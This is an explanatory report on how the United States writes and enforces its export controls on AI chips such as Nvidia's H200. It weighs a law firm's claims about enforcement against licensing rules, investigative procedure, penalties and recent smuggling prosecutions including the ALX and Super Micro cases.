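# How the United States Enforces Its Export Controls on AI Chips, and What Licensing Sales Does to Enforcement

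## The chip controls, the agencies that enforce them, and three claims about enforcement

The United States restricts the export of AI chips, the powerful processors that companies use to train and run advanced AI systems. The restrictions fall chiefly on China. American officials justify them mostly on military grounds, arguing that AI trained on these chips could help China design weapons and extend surveillance. The legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes the detailed rules, known as the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Anyone who wants to send a controlled chip to China needs a license from BIS. BIS also investigates people who ship without one, and the Department of Justice (DOJ) prosecutes willful violations. Until January 2026, BIS's default was to refuse licenses for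 China. Since then, it has been open to approving some.

The law firm Morrison Foerster made three claims about enforcement in *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, an article published on February 9, 2026. It wrote that enforcing the chip controls has been "a consistent priority across recent administrations", that more licensed trade will take more resources to monitor, and that a willingness to license some exports will "naturally increase enforcement pressure" against people who try to get around the rules.

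Morrison Foerster advises companies on compliance, and much of the article is compliance advice for chip sellers, data center operators and banks. Such a firm gains when clients take enforcement seriously, but it also sees government demands on its clients that outsiders never see. The claims are therefore worth testing against evidence from other sources.

The first claim holds only if BIS and DOJ put comparable effort into chip cases under each president. That effort should show in staff, investigations, charges and penalties, and in whether senior officials let investigators follow the evidence. The chip controls began in October 2022, so the only "recent administrations" to have enforced them are Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's second. Trump's first term is useful only for comparing export enforcement in general. The administrations are also hard to compare because agents may open a case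 under one president and prosecutors may bring charges under the next.

The claim about monitoring depends on chips being shipped under license in some quantity, and on license conditions that still bind the buyer after delivery. Neither is certain. In January 2026, the law firm Covington (2026) noted reports that the Chinese government had told companies it would not approve H200 imports, apart from exceptions such as research institutions. If buyers cannot take delivery, there is little to monitor. The claim is also only that monitoring is needed, not that anyone will do it. Congress approved a 23 percent increase in BIS's budget for fiscal year 2026, according to Morrison Foerster, but a larger budget does not show whether BIS does the monitoring.

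The claim about pressure is causal, and it is the hardest to test. The firm did not explain why licensing should have this effect. Perhaps a legal channel gives the government and the licensed sellers something to protect from smugglers. One could equally argue that buyers who can get chips legally have less reason to smuggle them, which would leave less to enforce. "Pressure" is also vague, because members of Congress can press an agency that does not respond.

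### What makes a chip controlled

BIS controls chips by what they can do, so the rules can cover a new model without naming it. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. Chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers, so multiplying by bit length makes speeds at different precisions comparable.

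The formula appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS stands for trillions of multiply-accumulate computations per second. In each one, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Neural network computation consists largely of these steps. The formula multiplies by 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations, so the speed on a manufacturer's datasheet normally includes the doubling already. If a chip's score varies with bit length, the highest score counts.

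A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls into the most restricted category. BIS's example of a chip exactly at the threshold performs 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, or 300 trillion at 16. A smaller chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also falls into this category if its performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters, with some exclusions) is at least 5.92.

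Nvidia's H200 makes a good worked example, because much of the policy of 2026 turns on it. The datasheet from NVIDIA (2023) gives a speed of 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, with a footnote: "With sparsity". Sparsity is a shortcut by which the chip skips zeros in the data. BIS does not count it, since the rule uses the figures for dense data, where the chip has to do all the work. On the datasheet of the H100, an earlier chip with the same headline speed, NVIDIA notes that the figures are half as large without sparsity. That leaves about 1,979 trillion operations per second, and

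1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800.

The 16-bit figures give the same result, since the chip does half as many operations on numbers twice as long. The H200's result is thus more than three times the 4,800 threshold.

The footnote matters because the January 2026 rule loosened controls only on chips with a TPP below 21,000. The H200 qualifies at 15,800, but it would be over the limit if its score included sparsity, at about 31,700. BIS names the H200 as an example of a chip below the ceiling, so it must be using the figure without sparsity. The same rule caps memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data to and from its memory, at 6,500 gigabytes per second. NVIDIA lists 4,800 for the H200.

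### Licenses and how BIS reviews them

A license is BIS's permission for a particular export, usually with conditions attached. Exporters need one for a first shipment out of the United States. The same controls cover reexports, which take the item from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, which change its user or use within the same country. ECRA, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50* (2021), requires other federal agencies to take part in licensing decisions as appropriate and forbids application fees. Commerce may later suspend or revoke a license.

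BIS reviews license applications under different policies. Under a presumption of denial, it refuses unless the applicant shows an exceptional reason to approve. Under case-by-case review, officials judge each application on its facts, with no presumption either way, and can still refuse. Under the October 2023 rule, a presumption of approval applied to many countries outside Country Group D:5, which consists of countries under a US arms embargo and includes China. Two buyers of the same chip could therefore both need a license but have very different chances of getting one.

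The license review policy affects how many companies apply, since few will prepare an application they expect to lose. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for exports from the United States to China. The agency predicted 100 more applications a year because it expected the change to encourage companies to apply. Its forecast doesn't show how many chips will be exported, since one application can cover a large order.

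### Who enforces the controls

BIS's licensing staff classify items and review license applications with the other agencies, while its enforcement agents investigate violations. Under ECRA, the agents may demand records, issue subpoenas, search and seize goods, carry firearms, execute warrants, make arrests and work undercover. They may also inspect a buyer before BIS grants a license and verify a shipment after it arrives. An end-use check is a visit to a foreign buyer to confirm that an item is where it should be and is being used as declared.

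BIS can impose civil penalties itself, but only DOJ prosecutors can bring a criminal case, and they must show that the defendant acted willfully. Civil and criminal cases over the same violation often proceed at the same time. The FBI, which is part of DOJ, also provides investigators, including counterintelligence agents for cases in which a foreign government may be behind the purchases. Customs officers, who are part of the Department of Homeland Security, inspect outgoing cargo and can hold a shipment if its paperwork looks wrong.

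The investigation of Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, shows how a case passes between these agencies. According to a joint statement by DOJ and Commerce (Department of Justice, 2026), Commerce opened the investigation in 2024 over possible diversion. Diversion means sending controlled items to a destination, user or use other than the one declared or permitted. In May 2025, Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, BIS agents carried out an end-use check with Singaporean officers and interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive, Alice Huang. DOJ then took the lead in the criminal investigation. The departments promised to pursue "any criminal conduct that may have occurred" and announced no charges. They issued this account in November 2026 in response to press reports they called inaccurate, so it gives only their side of a dispute.

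Commerce both polices exports and promotes them. Its International Trade Administration helps American companies find buyers abroad, while BIS, under the same secretary, stops some of their sales. ECRA contains both aims. It directs the government to use export controls only after "full consideration of the impact on the economy", and it ties national security to American companies' competitiveness in world markets. It also calls for "robust capabilities in monitoring, intelligence, and investigation". *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, a report for Congress (Fergusson and Kerr, 2021), described balancing security against export competitiveness as a problem that Congress and the executive branch had faced for decades.

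The decision to allow H200 sales had a plain commercial aim. President Trump said the policy would "support American jobs" and benefit taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS and is responsible for both its licensing and its enforcement, said in a Bureau of Industry and Security press release (2026) that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Officials could therefore cite the statute in support of either more sales or more raids, though none of this is evidence that anyone slowed a particular investigation.

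### The rules from 2018 to 2026

Trump signed the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) on August 13, 2018, as part of the annual defense act. It gave the regulations of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) a permanent legal basis, where before they had rested on the president's emergency economic powers. The first controls aimed at AI chips came under Biden, on October 7, 2022, when BIS began to require licenses to export advanced chips, and computers containing them, to China. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) put several of its provisions into force that day. BIS later defended moving so quickly by arguing that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire chipmaking equipment and stockpile components.

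In October 2023, BIS rewrote the thresholds. One commenter had complained that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the 2022 rule. BIS disagreed, but it simplified the calculation into the TPP test described above. More significantly, it extended the license requirement beyond China and Macau to many more countries and began to consider where a buyer's ultimate parent company is headquartered. The presumption of denial now also applied to a Chinese company's subsidiary in a third country.

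In January 2025, in Biden's last days in office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which it described as a framework to regulate the worldwide spread of the most advanced AI models and of large clusters of chips. The rule would have set up a tiered worldwide licensing system and put new controls on certain model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. BIS gave companies 120 days to comply with most of it. Trump returned to office before that period ended, and in May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

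Accounts differ on what happened to the rule after that. Morrison Foerster wrote in February 2026 that BIS had "rescinded" it, but the firm's later alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), dates the formal rescission to November 2026. Covington explained in January that the worldwide license requirement was still in the regulations and that the administration had only stopped enforcing it. The older requirements for China, the other listed countries and Chinese-headquartered companies elsewhere stayed in force throughout.

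Policy on the H20 reversed within the same year. Nvidia had designed this weaker chip for the Chinese market to fall below the October 2023 thresholds. In April 2025 Nvidia disclosed a new government license requirement for the chip, and the requirement halted sales. In July the company said officials had assured it they would grant licenses. In August Trump confirmed an arrangement under which Nvidia would pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

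The H200 decision went much further, because the H200 is far more powerful. On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that the United States would let Nvidia sell it to approved customers in China, with 25 percent going to the government. BIS implemented the announcement in the January 2026 rule. The latest step, an interim final rule of November 19, 2026, tightens controls by requiring licenses for AI chips going to five more countries and for chips going to data centers that provide large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster sees a long-term trend toward wider controls, reached "in fits and starts". That describes the scope of the rules fairly well but their severity less well, since BIS can now approve sales of a chip that it would have presumed to refuse in 2023.

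### Strict rules and vigorous enforcement

The strictness of the rules is separate from how hard agencies work to catch people who break them, and Morrison Foerster's first claim concerns only the agencies' effort. A president can loosen the rules and pursue smugglers harder at the same time. On the day of Trump's H200 announcement in December 2025, DOJ announced Operation Gatekeeper, a case against an alleged network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of AI chips to China. Similarly, in May 2025, BIS dropped enforcement of the AI Diffusion Rule and issued new guidance on the warning signs of diversion. Rules can also be strict but unenforced, as the worldwide license requirement was for a year and a half.

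The two still affect each other, so it is hard to infer effort from the number of cases. A stricter rule makes some previously lawful sales illegal, so prosecutions can rise even if agents work no harder. Licensing removes some offenses and creates others, such as breaking a license condition.

This affects how to read the administration's own figures. In the Megaspeed statement, the Departments of Justice and Commerce counted seventeen defendants charged in six chip-smuggling investigations under Trump, and an eighteen-fold increase in monetary penalties over the Biden administration. The penalty figure covers all export control cases, so it is weak evidence about chip enforcement. If effort did rise by anything close to eighteen-fold, it would be hard to call enforcement "consistent".

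## How a case is built, from a suspicious shipment to a penalty

An export case usually begins when two records of the same shipment don't match. The paperwork may name a buyer in Singapore while the payment comes from Hong Kong. Morrison Foerster lists end-use checks, cargo detentions at ports and whistleblower reports among the ways the government first learns of a problem. Agents then have to work out what the shipment contained, where it went and what the people who arranged it knew.

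### How agents learn of a suspicious shipment

Exporters of AI chips have to declare a shipment to the government before it leaves the country. The declaration, called electronic export information, covers the goods, their value, their classification under the export rules and the consignee, which is the party that will receive them. In a standard transaction, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the exporter files the information itself or hires an agent to do so, typically a freight forwarder, which arranges transport for other firms' goods. Under the bureau's guidance, an exporter that hires an agent still has its own duties, and the agent is responsible for whatever it files.

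Even a false filing helps investigators, because it commits the exporter to an account they can check against what the supplier sold, who paid, and what a customs officer finds in the crate. Several filings together may also look odd even if each looks normal on its own, as when a new company keeps sending expensive chips to the same few forwarders.

Supplier records cover the sale before export. Nvidia relies on companies such as Dell, Super Micro and Hewlett Packard Enterprise to build servers around its chips (Fortune, 2025). Those companies sell the servers to data center operators directly or through intermediaries. Each seller holds orders, invoices and whatever the customer said about the destination. Some turn buyers away. Gerut (2026), in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, described an alleged $170 million order for 750 servers that failed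 because of one company's compliance controls. The same buyers then allegedly tried to order 500 more. Refusing an order protects the supplier, but it gives investigators a lead only if the supplier also reports it.

Whistleblowers can give agents an insider's account of who knew the real destination, which shipping documents rarely contain. Agents still have to find evidence to back it up. Detaining the cargo gives them firmer evidence, because officers can open the boxes and compare the chips with the declaration. It also keeps the chips in the country during the inspection.

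An end-use check compares the paperwork with what is at the destination. An export control officer, a BIS official who works abroad, goes to the address on the documents, looks for the company and asks to see the chips. The officer has no power to search premises abroad, so the check depends on the buyer's consent and usually on help from the host government, as in the Megaspeed case.

Even a successful check shows only that the chips were in the building that day. The owner could move them a week later or rent them out over a network. If a check fails, it shows that something is wrong with the documents, but not where the chips are.

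### From an inquiry to charges

BIS can begin with an outreach visit, in which its agents explain the rules to a company without accusing it of anything. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) described the case of Eleview, a company that arranged shipments to Russia without the required licenses. Its shipping instructions, invoices, export filings and end-use certificates continued to contain false statements after BIS agents had visited and given it written guidance on warning signs and screening. A company that has received such a visit and guidance will struggle to argue that it did not understand its obligations.

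Once agents suspect a violation, they can send notices to preserve documents, issue administrative subpoenas, ask to interview key staff and, in some cases, make forensic copies of devices, according to Morrison Foerster. BIS issues its subpoenas without going to a judge first. If the recipient refuses to comply, a federal district court can order compliance and punish further refusal as contempt.

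BIS may then close the matter, send a warning letter, bring a civil case or refer the case to DOJ. In a referral, agents usually take their evidence to a U.S. attorney's office, where prosecutors decide whether they can show that someone broke the law on purpose. The agents then stay on the case. Many prosecutions start with a criminal complaint, which an agent supports with an affidavit. In one affidavit DOJ published, the agent drew on information from witnesses, other agents and Homeland Security Investigations, the investigative arm of the department that runs customs.

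The affidavit only has to show probable cause, a reasonable basis to believe that the defendant committed the crime. In another chip case, the agent stated in the published affidavit that it did not contain everything the agent knew. A complaint may therefore understate the government's evidence, and the defense has not yet had a chance to answer it. To take a felony case further, prosecutors normally need a grand jury indictment, and at trial they must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt.

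Meanwhile, BIS can pursue civil penalties over the same shipments. It must give the company notice and the opportunity for a hearing within the agency, though companies often settle instead. The civil and criminal cases can end together, as when the software company Cadence reached a joint settlement with BIS and DOJ in July 2025. Running both cases at once makes investigators' work harder, because executives who fear prosecution have good reason to stop answering BIS's questions.

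### What the government must prove

The main provision is section 4819 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, titled "Penalties." It forbids violating the export rules, a license or an order, as well as attempting, causing or conspiring to commit a violation. Of its subsections on criminal and civil penalties, only the criminal one includes the word "willfully," so BIS can fine a company that sent a controlled chip to China by honest mistake. BIS needs to show that the export required a license and that the company didn't have one.

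Some violations do require knowledge, even in a civil case. The law forbids selling, transporting or financing an item "with knowledge that a violation" has occurred or is about to occur. Suppose a server maker sells to a buyer in California, who then ships the servers to China. The server maker has not exported anything, so under this provision BIS would have to show that the server maker knew about the buyer's plan.

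For a criminal conviction, prosecutors must prove that the defendant acted willfully. Nate Charles, who used to prosecute export cases at DOJ, describes the test as whether the defendant knew the export was unlawful, in *Nvidia Chips, China, and What Prosecutors Have to Prove* (2026). He published this explanation after prosecutors charged three people on December 8, 2026 over servers that they allegedly diverted to China, including for Megaspeed. Courts have generally not required proof that a defendant knew the particular regulation, so a smuggler doesn't need to know how to calculate a chip's TPP to be convicted. But carelessness is not enough, because the defendant must have known that the conduct was against the law.

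People seldom admit to knowingly breaking the rules, so prosecutors look for concealment and for messages that show the reason for it. In one case that Gerut reported, a defendant allegedly told a partner to delete references to China from a sales pitch because they would "draw attention from US government". It is hard to explain a message like that as an innocent misunderstanding of the rules.

Charles also asks which regulations applied at the time. BIS has changed the chip rules repeatedly since October 2022, and a court has to judge each shipment by the rules in force when it was exported. Investigators looking at three years of exports may have to apply several versions of the rules.

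### The May 2025 guidance and the seller who does not ask

The export rules define knowledge broadly, to include "an awareness of a high probability", a phrase the law firm Hughes Hubbard quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Chip Guidance Signals Aggressive Enforcement on the Way, Law Firms Say*. Officials can infer that awareness if a seller deliberately avoids the facts. Whether BIS can hold a seller responsible for a customer's smuggling may depend on how many warning signs the seller saw and what it did about them.

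BIS published eleven such signs, or "red flags", for AI chips on May 13, 2025, in its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. Several concern the buyer's identity, such as a customer with almost no presence online, a company that will not disclose where its parent is headquartered, or a residential address on an order too large for personal use. Others concern the destination, such as a final consignee whose business gives it no reason to need large numbers of AI chips (a freight forwarder, for example), or a data center that cannot confirm it has the power, cooling and space to run them.

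In the same document, BIS advises sellers to check when a new customer incorporated and who owns it, and to ask for a signed statement of the end user and the intended use. It also recommends visiting data centers or using independent auditors. Data centers with more than 10 megawatts of capacity for AI servers should get extra scrutiny, because they could give Chinese companies access to a large amount of computing power.

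None of this creates a new offense, and BIS presents many of the steps as suggestions. Their legal force comes from the definition of knowledge, which includes awareness of a high probability. BIS warns that exporters may not "self-blind", or avoid information so they can later claim ignorance. If a seller sees several of the published red flags in one order and ships without asking questions, BIS has a strong argument that the seller was aware of a high probability of diversion. The seller is in a much better position if it asks, receives plausible answers and keeps a record of them, even if the customer lied. According to the law firm WilmerHale, a BIS official said the agency planned "more significant penalties" where red flags were present or exporters had not done adequate checks.

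Whether a seller needs a license can also depend on what the seller knows. BIS says a seller may need one if it knows that a data center abroad will use the chips to train an AI model "for or on behalf of" a company headquartered in China, and that the model will be used for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The law firm Hughes Hubbard reads the quoted phrase as covering indirect arrangements too.

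On their own, the first two red flags on the list are very weak evidence of smuggling. The first is a customer that received no advanced AI chips before October 2022, and the second is a customer that did but has received many more since. The boom in generative AI began at almost the same time as the controls, so most companies that have built large AI data centers fit one or the other. A residential address and a payment from an unrelated company in Hong Kong are much stronger evidence.

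The guidance also helps prosecutors less than it helps BIS. Ignoring red flags can establish that a seller knew diversion was likely, but a criminal case also requires proof that the seller knew its conduct was unlawful.

### Penalties, related charges and other tools

An individual who willfully violates ECRA faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. A company faces the same fine. The maximum civil penalty for each violation is a fixed amount or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Congress set the fixed amount at $300,000 in 2018, and it normally rises each year with inflation. The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, lists it as $374,474, the 2025 amount. The White House budget office (OMB) announced in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* that there would be no increase for 2026, because a government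 shutdown had left it without inflation data for October 2025. Agencies therefore still use the 2025 levels, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

For AI servers, the fixed amount hardly matters. The failed order for 750 servers at $170 million comes to about $227,000 per server. Twice that is about $453,000, which exceeds the fixed amount even for a single server. BIS sometimes asks for the full amount. In February 2026, it announced a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials, a maker of chipmaking equipment, over shipments worth $126 million, according to Gerut.

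A criminal fine of $1 million is small compared with such sums, but a convicted defendant also forfeits property used in the offense, the gross proceeds and the goods. BIS may then bar the person from exporting anything for up to ten years, and it can extend the bar to companies connected to that person.

Prosecutors often add other charges. A contractor with links to Super Micro pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). The smuggling statute covers people who buy, sell or conceal goods knowing that someone intends to export them illegally, so prosecutors can use it against a middleman who never ships anything abroad. Knowingly filing false export information is a separate crime, which helps when prosecutors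 can prove the lie more easily than the goods' destination. They can also charge money laundering if someone sends money into or out of the United States to promote the smuggling.

BIS also has tools that do not depend on a conviction. A temporary denial order stops a party from exporting when BIS believes a violation is imminent. Exporters need a license, which BIS usually refuses, to send specified items to a foreign party on the Entity List. In its May 2025 guidance, BIS said it may add foreign parties that train AI models for Chinese military purposes to the list "even where no violation of the EAR occurs". The list is therefore useful when the evidence would not support a prosecution, or when the people responsible will never stand trial in the United States. Both tools apply to named parties, however, so they are less effective against a shell company that its owners can replace.

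A warning letter is a milder step, in which BIS tells a company that it may have committed a violation but imposes no penalty. BIS also writes to suppliers about particular customers it considers a diversion risk, and it can inform a company that a specific export needs a license. After receiving such a letter, a company can no longer claim it had no reason to look closely.

### The ALX Solutions case

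In August 2025, DOJ charged two people with violating ECRA by exporting tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China. The two allegedly ran ALX Solutions, a small company in El Monte, California. The allegations come from the Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*, the court papers described in the BBC's *Chinese nationals charged with exporting Nvidia AI chips to China*, and Morrison Foerster's summary of the complaint. The BBC could not immediately find the defendants' lawyers for comment.

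| Step | What the government alleges | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Company records | ALX formed 20 days after BIS began requiring licenses for the chips. | Morrison Foerster |
| Export records | A December 2024 shipment and at least 20 earlier ones went to shipping and freight-forwarding companies in Singapore and Malaysia. | Justice Department |
| Export paperwork | ALX listed freight forwarders as the final buyers and classified controlled chips as low-technology goods. | Morrison Foerster |
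| Supplier's invoice | In 2023, ALX told Super Micro that an order worth more than $28.4 million was for a customer in Singapore. | BBC |
| End-use check | A US officer in Singapore could not verify that the chips had arrived, and the customer did not exist at the listed location. | BBC |
| Customs inspection | The December 2024 shipment contained restricted chips, including Nvidia's H100. | BBC |
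| Payments | The listed recipients paid nothing. Companies in Hong Kong and China paid instead, one of them $1 million in January 2024. | Justice Department |
| License records | Neither the company nor the defendants had applied for a license. | Justice Department |
| Search of the office and phones | The defendants had exchanged messages about sending chips to China through Malaysia to evade US law. | Justice Department |

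The customs inspection established what the chips were, and the license records showed that ALX had no permission to send them to China. To prove an illegal export, the government also had to show that China was the real destination, because chips for a genuine buyer in Singapore generally needed no license at the time. The payments and the use of forwarders as final buyers suggest that it was. The failed check is only limited evidence of this. It undermined the story on the Super Micro invoice, but the only conclusion drawn from it in the court papers is that ALX appeared to have shipped the products to "different end users".

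If DOJ describes the messages on the phones accurately, they provide the missing evidence of the destination and of the defendants' knowledge that the route was a way around the law. Without the messages, the government would have had a good civil case and a more circumstantial criminal one.

BIS issued its red flags in May 2025, after most of the alleged conduct, so the list wasn't available when Super Micro issued the invoice in 2023. But some of the signs were much older. American export enforcement slides from 2018, which the Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department hosts, warn of transactions with a freight forwarder as the final destination. Super Micro told the BBC that it was "firmly committed" to complying with export controls and would cooperate with the authorities.

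The ALX case has probably produced a conviction. On January 16, 2026, a Chinese national living in Southern California pleaded guilty in Los Angeles to conspiring to export AI chips worth "tens of millions of dollars" to China (Clough, 2026, *Calif. Resident Pleads Guilty To Shipping AI Chips To China*). In June, a California federal court sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day in prison for the same kind of conspiracy (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*). The court district, the charge and the sum involved fit ALX, but they don't prove that it is the same case. If it is, the sentence was a small fraction of the 20-year maximum that DOJ cited when it announced the arrests.

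### Where cases break down

Much of the evidence available to investigators in the ALX case was in California. Cases are harder to build when the evidence is abroad. ECRA lets BIS investigate outside the United States only as far as applicable law allows, and an American court cannot easily make a forwarder in Malaysia or a bank in Hong Kong hand over its records. Even foreign authorities who are willing to help may know little. Fortune reported in March 2025 that, after a preliminary investigation into servers that had passed through Singapore, the minister K. Shanmugam would say only that they "may contain Nvidia chips".

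ECRA reduces this problem by treating attempts and conspiracies as violations. Prosecutors can charge an agreement to send chips to China using messages and payments as evidence, without tracing every chip to a Chinese data center. The law does not help them arrest a buyer who stays in China.

Resale also makes chips harder to trace. When an American company buys chips in the United States, the sale is not an export, so there is no license application and no export filing. If that company later sends the chips abroad, it makes a filing, but the original seller may not know about it. Once the chips are in a foreign country, a further sale to China still needs a license but produces no US export filing, since the goods are not leaving the United States. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reported a CBS News finding that some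 US-based companies with Chinese owners had later leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia. Such a transaction may be legal, but investigators would need to know who the next user was, and the first seller's records may not show that. To extend the paper trail, BIS's guidance suggests that buyers promise to pass the export rules on to their own customers, but a dishonest buyer can sign the promise and ignore it.

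David Rybicki, a lawyer at K&L Gates, told Gerut that most investigations take years, and that those now under way will probably not lead to indictments or civil actions for several more. Complex evidence explains some of the delay, and handovers between agencies may explain some too. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended in 2025 that the government combine BIS, the Treasury's sanctions office and other agencies into one body that could share intelligence and enforce the rules in real time. The commission evidently thought the present division of work was a problem, but little public evidence shows how many months it adds to a typical chip case. By the time a case ends, forfeiture may still recover the money, but it is much less likely to recover chips that have been running in China for two or three years.

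## Prosecutions and penalties under three presidencies

Because export investigations take years, the president in office when a case ends may have had little to do with it. The agencies built the best-known case of Trump's first term, against the Chinese telecommunications equipment maker ZTE, while Barack Obama was president. In March 2017, less than seven weeks after Trump took office, ZTE agreed to plead guilty to sending American technology to Iran and to accept about $1.19 billion in civil and criminal penalties, part of it suspended.

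Trump's own administration penalized ZTE again in April 2018, when BIS found that the company had lied about disciplining the employees involved and barred American companies from supplying it. ZTE could not operate without American parts and stopped most of its business. Trump then wrote on Twitter that too many jobs in China were being lost and that he had told the Commerce Department to get ZTE back into business. In June, BIS agreed to lift the ban if ZTE paid another $1 billion, put $400 million in escrow, replaced its board and accepted compliance monitors chosen by BIS. The settlement was still severe, but Trump had softened a penalty during trade talks with China for reasons unrelated to the evidence. This counts against the view that export enforcement was a consistent priority in his first term.

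In April 2023, under Biden, BIS fined the American company Seagate $300 million for supplying more than seven million hard drives without a license to Huawei, a Chinese company on the Entity List. The sales ran from August 2020 to September 2021, so they too spanned two presidencies.

In February 2023, DOJ and Commerce had also set up the Disruptive Technology Strike Force. It brought together prosecutors and agents from the FBI, BIS and Homeland Security in a dozen metropolitan areas to keep advanced technology, including AI and supercomputing, away from China, Russia, Iran and other adversaries. The first five cases it announced, in May 2023, concerned stolen source code and supplies for Russia and Iran, not AI chips.

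It is unclear whether the strike force still operates. DOJ announced two chip cases in March 2026, in *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* and *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*. Both announcements list the investigating agencies at length, naming BIS, the FBI and, in the second, Homeland Security Investigations, but neither mentions the strike force. The departments may have let it lapse or may only have stopped using the name. Either way, agents from the same agencies still work on cases together.

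### AI chip cases since August 2025

DOJ appears to have charged nobody with smuggling AI chips while Biden was president. The first charges came in August 2025, against the two people behind ALX Solutions, and prosecutors had brought five more cases by October 2026. The administration's November count of seventeen defendants in six investigations matches the public record:

- two defendants in the ALX case
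- four in the Janford Realtor case
- four in Operation Gatekeeper, one of them a company
- three in a case over servers ordered in the name of Thai companies
- three in the Super Micro case
- one in the EarthMade case

The match suggests these six are all the chip cases DOJ had made public by then. Prosecutors added an eighteenth defendant in December. Only some of the eighteen have pleaded guilty, and the others are presumed innocent unless convicted.

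All the alleged schemes had to convince a seller or customs that chips bound for China were for someone else. Janford Realtor, a Florida company, was the simplest cover. According to Morrison Foerster, the indictment describes a front company with no legitimate role in the chip industry, whose operators wrote fake contracts naming end users in Malaysia and Thailand. Prosecutors said that Janford had never completed a real estate deal either, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). The chip counts come from a weaker source, Faisal's *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (2026), which reports that the defendants exported 400 A100s, an older Nvidia model, and that investigators stopped another 50 chips, all H200s.

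The people charged in Operation Gatekeeper allegedly used straw purchasers to hide who was buying the chips, and had the chips delivered to warehouses in the United States. Workers there allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a nonexistent company, SANDKYAN, and the shipping papers described the chips as "adapters" or similar parts. Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston-area company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025, two months before DOJ announced the operation. CyberScoop reported from court documents that they had exported or tried to export more than 7,000 H100 and H200 chips.

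The U.S. Department of Justice said in *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* that it had seized more than $50 million in Nvidia technology and cash, about a third of the $160 million at issue. The larger figure includes attempted exports, so some of the remaining chips may never have left the country, but the seizure clearly did not recover everything.

The Thai case concerns the failed $170 million order for 750 servers. One of the three defendants, Tommy Shad English, allegedly signed a certificate that the servers were not going to China and paid more than $20 million toward the order. He then asked the server company to copy his two partners on an email about its compliance review. An employee noticed that one partner's company was in China and found it "odd" that nobody from the Thai buyer was on the email. The chipmaker tried to verify the Thai end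 user in February 2024 and could not. DOJ filed its complaints more than two years later and charged the three with conspiracy, since no servers had moved.

### The Super Micro and EarthMade cases

The Super Micro case is by far the largest, and prosecutors say people inside the manufacturer ran the scheme. They charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The three allegedly had a company in Southeast Asia order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them through Taiwan to the buyer. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

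To satisfy Super Micro's compliance staff, the defendants allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of nonworking dummy servers. The compliance team recorded 2,107 machines in August 2025, according to EconoTimes, and prosecutors say the real ones were already gone. In December 2025, just before a Commerce Department inspection, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the dummies. Sun then allegedly answered questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm. If this account is right, inspectors doing end-use checks need to switch on some of the servers, because counting machines and reading serial numbers is not enough.

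The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, took the charges as evidence that companies cannot police themselves (*Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing*, 2026). But in the Thai case, two companies' checks stopped the order. Company controls seem to have stopped outsiders with a poor cover story, but not a co-founder who allegedly knew how to get orders approved.

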